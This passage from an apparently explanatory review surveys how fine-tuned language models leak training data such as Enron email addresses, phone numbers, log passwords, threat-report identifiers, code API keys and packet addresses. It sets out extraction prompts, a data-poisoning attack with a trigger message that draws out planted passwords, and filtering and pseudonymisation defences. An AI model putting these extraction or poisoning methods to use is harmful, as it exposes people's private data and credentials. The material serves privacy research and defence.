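The method is less suited to finding passwords. It predicts exact 50-token matches, so a model could retain a five-token password without the passage counting as memorised. It worked worst on passages that started with a high loss and were slow to learn, which tended to share the least text with the Pythia model's public pretraining data. A company's private values may well fall into this group. Savine found no link between how well the original model predicted a report and whether the fine-tuned model memorised it, perhaps because the medical reports were so alike. A low score is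 therefore a poor reason to leave a known password in the data.

### Why small company datasets combine these causes

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 50,000 log lines from the past three months. The backup password appears in 90 of them, one for each night. Three passes over the data with a batch size of 16 take 9,375 updates, and the password appears 270 times, about once every 35 updates. The company probably starts from a large pretrained model, which can memorise more than a small one, and trains on its own records last.

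Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases among the more than a billion word sequences used to train Gmail's Smart Compose. The model showed no sign of memorising a phrase that appeared once. A phrase that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, too low for their extraction method to recover it. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a planted number that appeared four times.

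The two models differed in more than the size of their data, but Zhu and colleagues also found that membership inference became less effective as they increased the fine-tuning data from a quarter of their dataset to all of it. Few companies can collect a billion records to make secrets a smaller share of their data, and more logs from the same servers would contain more copies of the same passwords. Cutting training from three passes to one would still expose the model to the backup password 90 times, while masking the password in the logs beforehand would prevent any exposure.

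## What has leaked from models trained on email?

Language models trained on email have reproduced real people's addresses and phone numbers, two credit card numbers, a social security number and verbatim passages. Almost all of this evidence comes from one collection, the Enron corpus.

### The Enron corpus

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the Enron email corpus during its 2002 investigation of the company. The corpus contains at least half a million emails from 158 employees, some of whom had sent card and social security numbers. Researchers still use it because companies rarely publish their staff's email. It is also part of the Pile, a public text collection used to train the Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J models. When one of these models produces an address, a researcher can search the Pile for it.

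The Enron corpus has several weaknesses as a test set. The emails are more than 20 years old and come from one company. They include no Zoom or Teams invitations, for example, which put a meeting ID and passcode in a fixed format. Most Enron addresses also follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model can guess them without having memorised them.

A third problem, which affects fine-tuning experiments, is that the Enron emails have been public for so long that a model may have learned some of them in pretraining. Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so researchers who fine-tune a model on these emails should run the same test on the original model. Wang and Asokan did this with LLaDA and found that the original model could recover almost none of the missing phone numbers.

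### Early results

In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) asked whether a model that can recall an email address can also link it to its owner. They tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 names and addresses from the Enron emails, leaving out Enron's own addresses because they were too easy to guess.

The largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, recovered 285 addresses (8.8%) when prompted with the 200 tokens that came before each address in the training data. It recovered only one when the prompt contained just a name, in the form "the email address of [name] is".

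A prompt that imitated the header of a quoted email worked better. Mail programs often put an "Original Message" line above a quoted email, followed by the sender's name and address. With this header, the model recovered 40 addresses, but without the "Original Message" line it recovered none. The header prompt succeeded for 1.24% of the addresses in the training data and 0.19% of an equal number that were absent from it, so the model probably learned most of the 40 in training.

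Huang and colleagues concluded that an attacker was unlikely to obtain a chosen person's email address. The model's success rate rose to 37% when they gave it the right domain and five examples from that domain, but a simple rule for guessing addresses got 47%.

Larger models did somewhat better. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on models with up to 20 billion weights. With the header prompt, the largest recovered 3.3% of the addresses. Given only names, it recovered fewer than 1% of phone numbers. These tests used the models as released, but later fine-tuning can recover links between Enron names and addresses that ordinary prompts miss.

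In *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune a version of GPT-3 to sort Enron emails into seven folders. When they left out the special separator that had ended every training prompt, the model wrote longer text, which could leak more than the folder names it was trained to output.

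In 1,800 such queries, the fine-tuned model produced about 250 distinct details that were in the fine-tuning emails and that the original GPT-3 had not produced in the same number of queries. This figure overstates the harm to individuals, because only 51 of the details were people's names. Another 92 were organisations, and most of the rest were dates, sums of money and places. About one in 40 of all the details the fine-tuned model produced was in the fine-tuning data.

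In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 149 emails to write the body of a message from its subject line. The model reproduced more than a quarter of the details in those emails, and did so about as often when the subject lines came from other emails. An employee could therefore see details from a colleague's message while drafting an unrelated one. This time they did not subtract the original model's output, so the count may include some names that GPT-3 could already produce before fine-tuning.

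### Phone numbers after fine-tuning

Al Sahili and colleagues measured how much repetition in fine-tuning data affects memorisation. They used LoRA to fine-tune two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on Enron emails. They placed 2,000 samples, each containing a phone number and the text before it, among 14,500 ordinary messages. Of these samples, 1,000 appeared once, and four groups of 250 appeared two, three, four and five times respectively.

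They then prompted each model with the text that preceded a number and used greedy decoding. An extraction counted only if every digit was right:

| Share of phone numbers extracted from | Appeared once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The small drop for Llama between three and four appearances amounts to seven phone numbers out of 250, which could easily be chance.

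The most worrying rates are for numbers that appeared only once, because removing duplicate emails would not have protected them and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. However, some of these numbers may have appeared more often, since a number counted in one sample might also have been in the signature of an ordinary message. The rates also cover only the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how many numbers the original models could have produced. Pretraining probably explains few of them, given how little LLaDA recovered before fine-tuning.

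This attacker has the exact text before each number. A colleague who received the email would have that text too, but would already have the number. The attack is more useful to someone who has a partly redacted copy or an earlier message that ends in the same signature.

An attacker who can read log-probabilities can also tell fairly well which extracted numbers are correct. When Al Sahili and colleagues ranked the numbers by the probability the model assigned to each, a correct number ranked above an incorrect one about 91% of the time for both models.

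### Addresses from an empty header

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, studied an attacker who knows much less, with no names or stolen emails and access only to the model's text output. The prompt was an email header with "From:", "To:", "Subject:" and similar lines left blank.

They sent 5,000 of these prompts to GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and repeated the run three times with different random seeds. On average, each run produced 374 distinct email addresses from the Enron part of the model's training data, about 0.4% of the 86,689 addresses on the list they used for verification.

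The opening words of real training emails were hardly better as prompts. They produced 413 addresses per run, and the difference could be due to chance. Sentences written to elicit an address, such as "please send an email to", produced only 114. Real openings did help with phone numbers, producing 180 per run compared with 76 for the empty header.

Larger models leaked far more addresses. The four Pythia models in the study had the same design and training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. With the empty header, the average number of verified addresses per run was 1 for the model with 70 million weights, 6 for 160 million, 88 for 410 million and 263 for 1.4 billion. The largest model was about nine times the size of the 160-million-weight model and leaked about 40 times as many addresses.

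Repetition had an equally large effect. Makhlouf and colleagues pooled the results of all 63 runs, covering seven models and three kinds of prompt, and grouped the addresses by how often they appeared in the training data:

| Appearances in the training data | Addresses in the group | Recovered in at least one run | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
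| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Phone numbers followed the same pattern, rising from 1.4% for those that appeared once to 26.3% for those that appeared at least 46 times.

An address that appeared once was therefore very unlikely to leak, but the fine-tuned models leaked at least a third of the phone numbers that appeared once. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, partly because the empty header doesn't point the model towards any particular address. Huang and colleagues' 8.8% rate for a pretrained model is a closer comparison, because they also supplied the text before each address. The fine-tuned models still leaked at much higher rates despite being smaller, which suggests that fine-tuning is riskier than pretraining.

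Most of the address-like strings the models produced were false. With the empty header, GPT-J produced 4,963 such strings per run, so only one in 13 matched the Enron list. Some of the others may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile. An attacker targeting a private company could email each address and see which messages bounce. Some matches may have been guesses based on the first.last@enron.com pattern.

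### Why email repeats identifiers

Replies often quote the earlier messages, including their signatures. Suppose Hanna Bakker and Joe Tilley take turns sending ten emails, starting with Hanna, and each reply quotes everything before it. If Hanna's signature includes her phone number, the number from her first email appears in all ten messages, the one from her second appears in eight, and so on. The thread contains 30 copies of her number, although she wrote only five emails. A program that deletes identical messages would remove none of these copies, because no two messages are the same.

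Models can leak private data from emails even when quoted text is removed before training. For *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues trained models on individual Enron employees' mail after removing quoted text, automatic messages and emails sent to the whole company. They still extracted two credit card numbers and one social security number.

Headers also make the attack easier because every employee knows their format. An insider can write a header prompt without having seen any of the training data, and can include a colleague's name in it, as Huang et al. did.

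A single email usually contains details of several people. Hanna's message about the server room includes the address of Joe, who works for a supplier and may not know that Hanna's employer trains models on its mail. If Hanna asks the company to remove her emails from the training data, her phone number will remain in every reply that quoted her. To remove it, the company would need to search all mailboxes for the number itself.

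### Email completion and reply products

A product that suggests text to many users could suggest one person's private words to another. Google's first such product largely avoided this risk. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that suggested short replies and assisted with 10% of the replies people sent from phones in Inbox by Gmail. According to Chen and colleagues, the system's suggestions came from a fairly small list that people had checked. A system like this can't suggest a stranger's phone number unless someone puts it on the list.

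Smart Compose writes freer text, so Google needed other protections. Chen and colleagues replaced names and contact details with placeholders, and removed quoted and forwarded messages, greetings and sign-offs. They also replaced infrequent words and limited the English model to the 50,000 most common words. In the thread between Hanna and Joe, removing quoted text would cut the copies of her phone number from 30 to five. Replacing phone numbers would remove those five too, if the program recognised them all.

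Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose with canaries, which were planted phrases of five or seven random words. The tester knew the first two and last two words, and ranked the possibilities for the one or three words in the middle. With three unknown words and a vocabulary of 50,000, 125 trillion phrases are possible. Even at the highest exposure in that test, about 10 bits, about 120 billion phrases would rank ahead of the canary.

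This is good evidence that the model did not memorise rare phrases like those tested, but a company with far less mail can't assume the same protection.

Google also trained a small separate model on each user's recently sent mail, so that suggestions would reflect that person's vocabulary, and blended its predictions with the shared model's. On a test account, the shared model completed "Will this work for sm" as "small group", while the blended model suggested "smartcompose". This design keeps personal phrases out of the shared model, so they are suggested only to the person who wrote them.

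*Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed at Microsoft for directly finding text that a model leaks from one user to another. The attacker is assumed to type some text and press the Tab key to accept whatever the model suggests. The researchers gave a model real text from its training data and collected every sequence that it continued correctly and that only one user had written. They used Reddit posts, which carry a user name, instead of private email.

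A small model trained on posts from 4.4 million users completed 3,757 sequences that each came from only one user. Of the 759 that were longer than nine tokens, 728 were sentences that automated accounts had posted at least 50 times. Counting how many users wrote a phrase is therefore safer than counting how often it appears, because one user can repeat a phrase many times. In email, though, quoted replies copy an employee's signature into colleagues' mailboxes, so a company should remove quoted text before it counts users.

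The test also needs a baseline. A larger model completed 333,099 unique sequences after fine-tuning on Reddit posts, but it completed 115,920 before fine-tuning, when it had not trained on those posts. Inan and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities that the two versions of the model assigned to each sequence.

In *Combing for Credentials*, Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can make such leaks more likely by adding messages to the training data. They simulated a reply-suggestion product by fine-tuning GPT-2 on pairs of Reddit messages and replies, and planted made-up login names and passwords in the replies. The attacker can send messages only through the product, which controls how they reach the model, but can also open two accounts and send emails between them. If the company trains on those emails, the model can learn to answer a trigger message,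 such as "Give me all passwords", with text in the same format as real passwords.

Each planted secret appeared ten times, and training made ten passes over the data. With 20 queries, the attacker recovered on average 37 of 100 passwords, 22 of 100 login names and 17 of 100 complete pairs. Direct access to the model raised the average for complete pairs to 31. Stopping training after two passes reduced the complete pairs to about one in 100, but the attacker still recovered 22 passwords.

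The team had run a program to remove personal identifiers before training, but it did not remove the secrets. Some of the planted login names had no "@" or domain, so a filter that looks for full email addresses could miss them. Lukas and colleagues have also studied leakage from models trained on scrubbed email.

These experiments show that hiding a model behind a product doesn't reliably stop it from leaking, and that anyone whose messages enter the training data may be able to influence what the model reveals. In a company that trains on staff email, that includes every employee and possibly every outsider who emails them. The experiments used planted secrets and an old model, so they don't measure how often a commercial product leaks.

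### Contact details and message content

Most experiments on email count addresses and phone numbers, because a program can find and check them. The evidence that an attacker can also recover what someone wrote depends heavily on what the attacker already has.

Hayes et al. and Borkar et al. both found that Pythia models can reproduce text from Enron emails when prompted with the words that came before it. Some of this text is likely to be disclaimers and other standard wording, so their extraction rates don't measure how many private statements the models retained.

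None of these experiments recovered the content of a person's messages from their name alone. The fine-tuned GPT-3 came closest to revealing content without being given the real opening of an email. Many of the details it produced related to Enron and the California energy scandal, which could tell an outsider what the company's staff were discussing, but not what a particular employee had written.

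The usual tests could also miss a serious leak of this kind because they require an exact match. If Hanna's email said "I'm at the hospital until noon" and the model answered "Hanna was in hospital that Thursday", the answer would not count as a leak. To catch this, a company could ask the model about known private events and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the emails about those events or the replies that quoted them.

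## What has leaked from models trained on security logs and incident records?

Most of the direct evidence on security records comes from synthetic vulnerability scans and public threat reports. No one appears to have published an extraction test on a model trained on a large collection of real, raw logs. The closest large-scale evidence comes from models trained on code, which have reproduced secret keys that developers left in their programs.

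*Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) reports a survey of 45 industry experts, who most often regarded IP addresses, MAC addresses, hostnames and file paths as sensitive. Of the experts, 86% considered IP addresses sensitive, and these addresses appear in 80% of software logs.

### Planted identifiers in vulnerability scans

Kapelinski and Kreutz started from 70,951 vulnerability-scan records held by the incident-response team of Brazil's national research network. Each record describes a flaw the scanner found on a machine, and can include the machine's name, addresses and operating system. The real records map the networks of universities and public bodies, so the researchers couldn't release them and instead generated the same number of synthetic records, with made-up names and addresses and similar proportions of each category. A classifier could still tell the two sets apart almost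 perfectly (an AUC of 98%), mainly because the descriptions differed in length.

The training data consisted of 3,000 records from the synthetic set, plus further records containing 20 canaries, each of which appeared in ten. The canaries were IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, MAC addresses, full hostnames and names of assets. Some looked out of place, such as IP addresses from a range reserved for documentation, while others followed realistic patterns, such as Brazilian hostnames.

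The researchers trained LoRA adapters for four models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Training made three passes over the data, so each canary came up about 30 times. They compared four training regimes:

- Unprotected training used a batch size of 4, which gives about 2,400 updates.
- Large-batch training used a batch size of 32, which gives about 300 updates, and stored the base model's weights in 4 bits each to save memory.
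- The third regime added DP-SGD, a training method that limits and blurs each record's influence, with a privacy limit of ε = 8.
- The fourth used DP-SGD with a stricter limit of ε = 2.

Training each combination of model and regime with three random seeds produced 48 adapters. Training on pseudonymised records produced another 48, for a total of 96.

To measure exposure, they ranked each canary against 100 similar values, such as other addresses in the same part of the network. The maximum is log₂(101), or 6.66 bits. Kapelinski and Kreutz give the chance level as about 1 bit, but that is the median for random ranks. The mean is about 1.40 bits, which is the right comparison for their results because they report means:

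| Mean exposure in bits | Unprotected | Large batch | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | 3.49 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | 3.60 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 4.48 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 2.51 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 4.98 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 2.92 |

An exposure of 4.98 bits corresponds to a rank of about 3 out of 101. A customer who received the unprotected Llama adapter and already knew most of a server's address could expect to find the rest near the top of a ranked list of candidates. The study didn't test whether the models would write the identifiers when prompted, so an attacker who could see only the model's text output might recover much less.

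Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but the guarantee covers only the pretraining data, so it did not protect the canaries in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning without differential privacy, the canaries' exposure was about the same in VaultGemma as in Gemma.

Realistic identifiers had higher exposure than out-of-place ones in three of the four models. In Qwen3, for example, mean exposure was 4.88 bits for realistic identifiers and 3.85 bits for out-of-place ones. Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest that the models had already learned the documentation addresses from public text and gave neighbouring addresses similar probabilities, whereas the realistic hostnames were rarer combinations of tokens. A company that audits a model only with obviously fake values could therefore underestimate the risk to its real ones.

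### Fewer updates or differential privacy?

Large-batch training reduced mean exposure by 36% to 66% compared with unprotected training. Adding DP-SGD made no statistically significant difference. A company that compared only the first and last columns of the table would wrongly credit differential privacy with this reduction.

To find the cause, Kapelinski and Kreutz stopped unprotected training after about 300 updates. This reproduced an average of 100% of the reduction, ranging from 66% to 132% across models. They concluded that the number of updates explained most of the effect.

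However, stopping early also reduces repetition. With a batch size of 4, 300 updates cover only 1,200 of the 3,200 records, so each canary would come up about four times instead of 30. This control leaves unclear whether the models memorised less because they received fewer updates or because they trained on the canaries less often.

Another of their experiments better separates the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates. They kept all three passes and the base model's full precision, and changed only the batch size, raising it to 32. Each canary still appeared about 30 times, but in about 300 updates. This produced at least 93% of the reduction in memorisation in Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama. In VaultGemma it produced about 40%, and storing the weights in 4 bits had a larger effect. Fewer updates therefore seem to reduce memorisation in most of these models even when repetition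 stays the same.

The researchers used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, and the higher rate could bring back some of the memorisation.

Differential privacy is still useful despite these results. Its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, and in two of the models exposure had already fallen to chance before DP-SGD was added.

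### What pseudonymisation removed

For the second set of adapters, a program replaced every identifier in the records' structured fields with a label such as [IP_ADDRESS_6975bab4]. It computed the label from the identifier and a secret key, so the same address always received the same label. Kapelinski and Kreutz planted the canaries before this step. They then measured the exposure of both the original identifiers and the labels. For unprotected training, the results were:

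| Mean exposure in bits | Original identifier, raw training data | Original identifier, pseudonymised data | Label, pseudonymised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 3.39 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| VaultGemma | 3.60 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3 | 4.36 | 2.60 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.2 | 4.87 | 2.16 | 0.99 |

The first column differs slightly from the earlier table because the researchers averaged the canaries in another way.

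Pseudonymisation reduced the exposure of the original identifiers by 40% to 61%. These percentages understate its effect, because even identifiers a model was not trained on have an average exposure of about 1.40 bits. Exposure in Gemma and VaultGemma fell to that level, so the test detected no remaining memorisation in them.

It is harder to explain why exposure stayed above chance in Qwen3 and Llama, since the structured fields no longer contained the original identifiers. With 20 canaries, random ranks would give a mean exposure between about 0.8 and 2.0 bits 95% of the time, so Qwen3's 2.60 bits is unlikely to be luck. The program didn't pseudonymise the free-text descriptions, so some identifiers could have survived there, but the synthetic descriptions came from a public database of software flaws, which is unlikely to contain a made-up hostname.

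The most likely explanation is that the original models already assigned some of the canaries a higher probability than their alternatives. A hostname such as prod-srv-042 may be more probable under a model than one with a different number. The results for the labels fit this explanation. Their characters are random, so a model has no basis for ranking one label above another before training, and their mean exposure stayed between 0.88 and 1.63 bits in all 16 combinations of model and regime, which is consistent with chance.

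The study didn't measure exposure before any fine-tuning, which would have settled the question. If the explanation is right, the large-batch and DP-SGD results for Qwen3 and Llama also overstate memorisation. Across the regimes, adapters for these two models scored 1.94 to 2.61 bits on originals that the structured fields didn't contain, not far below the 2.51 to 3.20 bits they scored after large-batch or DP-SGD training on the raw records.

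### A model too weak to test the trade-off

None of the 96 adapters was much use for the task Kapelinski and Kreutz tested, rating flaws as low, medium, high or critical. They measured F1, which combines the share of a category's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that category. On 600 new records, F1 averaged over the four categories was between 0.19 and 0.28, while random guessing would score about 0.20. The best average accuracy was 30%, but always answering "medium" would have been right 33% of the time.

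Incident-response teams can usually look up a flaw's severity, so the researchers used this task only as a probe. The unprotected model couldn't do the task and had almost no performance to lose, so the study can't show how much large batches, DP-SGD or pseudonymisation would reduce a useful model's performance. A model might also need many more updates to become useful, and those updates could bring the memorisation back.

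### Identifiers from threat reports

In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) tried to extract training data from models trained on threat reports, which describe how attackers broke into organisations and what tools they used. In their scenario, several organisations pool such reports to train a shared model, and an insider at one organisation tries to recover another's details. The experiment itself used public reports.

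They first trained Llama 2 (7 billion weights) on a public database of known software flaws. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,093 records about software flaws, derived with the help of GPT-4 from reports on hacking groups. They fine-tuned another copy on 12,945 sentences about attacks, each paired with a code for the technique involved. They trained each copy for 14 passes over its fine-tuning data.

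The attacker had a redacted copy of the training data and used the remaining text as prompts. The researchers counted an identifier as leaked if the model's output contained an exact match for it:

| Share of identifiers leaked | Records about software flaws | Sentences about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 12.15% |
| Email addresses | 13.64% | 12.90% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 21.92% |
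| Port numbers | 19.23% | 18.46% |
| Software versions | 19.35% | 20.43% |

The match could come from anywhere in the training data, so a leaked address didn't have to belong to the incident in the prompt.

### How many of these were guesses?

Batan Arachchige and colleagues attribute the higher rates for ports and versions to repetition, noting that port 80 appears in many records. But port 80 is the standard port for unencrypted web traffic, so any model that writes about servers will eventually mention it. The published percentages for the first dataset are consistent with a total of only 52 port numbers, ten of which leaked. A model could match ten by mentioning the most common ports, without having memorised any report.

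If the model produces a software version that appears in the threat reports, it may not have learned that version from them. The first stage of training used a database of flaws and the products they affect, so the model could have learned many version numbers there.

IP addresses are much harder to guess. If a dataset contained 100 random IPv4 addresses and a model produced 100,000 random ones, the expected number of matches would be

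100 × 100,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.002

Luck therefore can't explain a 12% leak of unusual addresses, although a model could easily guess a few, such as 192.168.1.1, because they are standard settings. The threat reports were also public, so Llama 2 may have learned addresses from them in pretraining.

The training method is another reason for doubt. The researchers calculated the loss only on the model's answers. In the second dataset, the answer was a technique code, and any address would have been in the input sentence. This fine-tuning doesn't directly train a model to predict the address, yet the second model leaked about as much as the first.

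The study did not run the same prompts on Llama 2 before fine-tuning or after the first stage of training, so it is unclear how many matches resulted from training on the threat reports. Its figures of 12% to 22% may include many identifiers that came from chance or earlier training. They are good evidence that the models' output contained real identifiers, but not that fine-tuning caused the leak.

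### Filtering the prompts and answers

The researchers' defence is also called CTIGuardian. A second language model, either GPT-4o mini or Mistral 7B, checks each prompt and refuses requests for identifiers. It also rewrites the fine-tuned model's answers to remove any identifiers. It needs no additional training because its instructions include a few worked examples of each task.

The researchers labelled 1,000 prompts from each dataset by hand to test the first step. GPT-4o mini correctly classified 94.1% of the prompts from the first dataset and 92.8% from the second. It let through 10.4% and 4.3% of the harmful prompts, while Mistral let through 20.1% and 16.8%. Even a perfect prompt filter wouldn't have stopped every leak, because harmless prompts could also produce identifiers. One prompt was the start of a sentence about attackers stealing account credentials, and the fine-tuned model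 continued it with details that included IP addresses.

With both steps in place, GPT-4o mini removed every matching IP and email address but left up to 1.9% of ports and 6.7% of software versions. Mistral also removed the IP and email addresses but left up to 7.7% of ports and 10.8% of versions. Ports and versions are also the values a model could most easily guess.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared this with Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that finds personal information and replaces it with placeholders. Presidio handled ordinary addresses well but often missed port and version numbers, which are short and have little around them to identify them. It also missed some altered addresses, such as name[at]gmail.com. Security analysts often write addresses this way so that nobody clicks on them by accident.

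CTIGuardian leaked less than Presidio in every category, even after the researchers gave Presidio extra patterns to search for. Some of the difference may come from refusals, because CTIGuardian could refuse a prompt, while Presidio only processed answers.

Presidio changed the text less. Its edited answers scored 99.6% to 99.9% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 96.1% to 97.6% for GPT-4o mini. This measure doesn't show whether an answer is still useful. An analyst who asks which versions of a program are vulnerable needs the details that CTIGuardian is meant to remove.

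The GPT-4o mini version has another drawback for a company that wants to keep its records in-house, because an outside provider receives the prompts and unedited answers. Neither version protects a model whose weights the attacker already has, because the attacker can run it without the filter.

### Models that generate company logs

NVIDIA's log generators are closer to real company data. NVIDIA trained one model with 120 million weights from scratch on about 39 million characters of logs from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and another of the same size on only 4.7 million characters of SharePoint logs. It trained a third model on cloud logs from a single security incident. These datasets are tiny compared with those used to train most language models.

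NVIDIA didn't measure leakage. It compared the generated logs with the real ones only as a sanity check that the models weren't producing identical logs. That check can't rule out a leak. If a model reproduced the backup server's log line with a new timestamp, the result would differ from every real line but could still contain the password Tulip-7719.

One of NVIDIA's experiments suggests that information can pass between users. The team put a username before each log entry during training so that it could later request logs for a particular person. Entries from very active users turned up in the logs generated for others. NVIDIA treated this as a quality problem, but it could also be a privacy problem if the entries contained real details of a colleague's activity.

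The generated logs sometimes left out rare values, which is only mildly reassuring because an attacker can prompt the model with the text that leads up to one. NVIDIA also reports that generation still worked when the team hashed fields containing personal information, so a generator may not need real names to be useful.

### Credentials recovered from code models

Secret keys in programs resemble passwords in logs in that both are hard to guess and often follow a fixed piece of text, such as "api_key =" or "--pass". Developers have published many keys by mistake. GitGuardian, a security company that sells tools for finding them, counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2024, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026).

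Many of the keys that code models produce are made up. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) describes a test in which GitHub's Copilot assistant produced 2,702 plausible credentials. The researchers found 200 of them, or about 7%, on GitHub. Only two worked when tested, and both were examples from documentation.

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, recovered 1,076 real secrets from five open code models. They counted a secret as real if it still worked, or if they could find it on GitHub and it wasn't a usage example. They searched for six types of secret, some less harmful than others. Stripe's test keys, for example, can't move real money.

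Nie and colleagues also compared the token probabilities of 100 real and 100 invented Google keys. The first few tokens of the real keys had fairly low probabilities, but by the tenth token the probabilities were above 0.9. The probabilities for the invented keys remained scattered. An attacker who can read log-probabilities can use this difference to discard many invented keys, and an auditor can use it to decide which keys to replace first.

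These secrets came from public code, and the models had often been pretrained on huge datasets. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to a company's situation. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, on code samples containing 100 keys for each of five online services, with each key in one sample. The researchers had kept the keys private, so the models could hardly have learned them in pretraining.

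Direct queries that returned only text recovered an average of 28 to 44 of the 100 keys per service, depending on the model. The prompts were altered versions of standard code, so this attacker didn't need the exact training text. Results varied between services, from three Stripe test keys in one model to 59 Google keys in another. The researchers' own method raised the averages to between 34 and 49.

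This agrees with the email experiments, in which fine-tuned models leaked phone numbers from single samples. It suggests that a credential in a company's fine-tuning data can be at risk even if it appears only a few times, at least when the dataset is small.

Zhao and colleagues also obtained keys from three deployed models, including GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found every key on GitHub. They didn't try to use the keys, for ethical reasons, so some may be expired, or may be harmless examples like the two working keys from Copilot.

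Passwords in logs are harder to find than these keys. A Google key starts with four known letters and has a fixed length, which helps both an attacker and a program that scans training data for secrets. A password like Tulip-7719 has no known beginning or standard length.

### The missing test on real logs

Outside researchers can rarely run an extraction test on a company's logs because they can't obtain them. *LLM-based event log analysis techniques* (2025) notes that few security datasets are available and that event logs contain personal information about what people do on their devices. Many of the models listed in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) were developed on the same few public collections, which come from supercomputers and a distributed file system. *OpenSOC-AI* (2026) used 500 examples built from public web server, firewall and login records. Researchers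 would learn little about the passwords and hostnames in a private company's logs by extracting text from models like these.

Other teams avoid the problem by not training on logs. Ma and colleagues, for instance, show Llama 3 a few log lines in each prompt and store the templates it finds, so the model's weights never change.

Some models have enough training data for a realistic test, including SecEncoder, the Microsoft log model from Bulut and colleagues. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) describes another, trained on about 19 million log entries, with host identifiers attached to each session. The owner of such a model could run the test privately and publish only the extraction rates. The owner would need to plant canaries in ordinary log lines, compare the results with those of a model trained without the canaries, and test for leaks of passwords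 in command lines. Neither the Brazilian scan records nor the threat reports were used to test for leaks of such passwords.

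## What has leaked from models trained on network traffic?

Models that generate network traffic have reproduced real IP and MAC addresses from their training data, as well as some of the connections between machines. Some did so after a single pass over the data. The studies tested only models that produce synthetic traffic, which can repeat an address in their output, and not models that label traffic as normal or suspicious.

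### What encryption leaves visible

The packet from 10.20.4.17 in the earlier example starts with three headers. The Ethernet header holds the source and destination MAC addresses. The IP header holds the source and destination IP addresses, the packet's length and its "ttl" value. The TCP header holds the port numbers and the flags that open and close a connection. A flow is a series of packets with the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. One visit to a web page can create many flows.

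HTTPS leaves these headers readable because routers need the addresses to deliver the packet. Anyone who can see the packets can also measure their size and timing. Jin, Hè and Apostolaki (2025) note in *Assessing User Privacy Leakage in Synthetic Packet Traces* that these can reveal which websites a person visits, even through a VPN. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* describes a similar attack on AI agents that search the web for a user. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 domains per request, and the attackers used only the IP addresses and timing of the visits to infer the user's prompt and personal traits.

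### How traffic becomes tokens

A sequence model takes each packet as a sequence of tokens. *NetSSM* (2025) introduced a traffic generator of the same name that treats each byte as one token, with a value from 0 to 255. The IP address 10.20.4.17 becomes the four tokens 10, 20, 4 and 17, and a MAC address becomes six tokens. Extra tokens mark where each packet begins and label the type of traffic, such as Netflix.

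*TrafficLLM* uses hexadecimal digits, so the same address becomes 0a140411. Its developers extended an ordinary language model's tokenizer with one trained on raw traffic, so the model could take both written instructions and packets. They chose to keep all header information instead of selecting useful fields, so addresses enter the training data unless someone removes them. Other models also take in timing. For example, NetFound, which *Talk Like a Packet* (2026) tested on predicting traffic volume, receives each packet's size, direction and time since the previous packet.

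Packet headers are even more regular than log lines. In a standard Ethernet capture, the source IP address always occupies bytes 27 to 30 of the packet and the destination address occupies bytes 31 to 34, so a model learns addresses at the same positions in every packet.

### Four generators and five datasets

The broadest test of leakage is *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, in which Tran, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four generators:

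| Generator | Type of model | How it represents headers | What it generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficLLM | Language model (a fine-tuned GPT-2) | Hexadecimal digits | Headers of the first packet |
| NetSSM | State-space model | Bytes | Headers of every packet in a capture |
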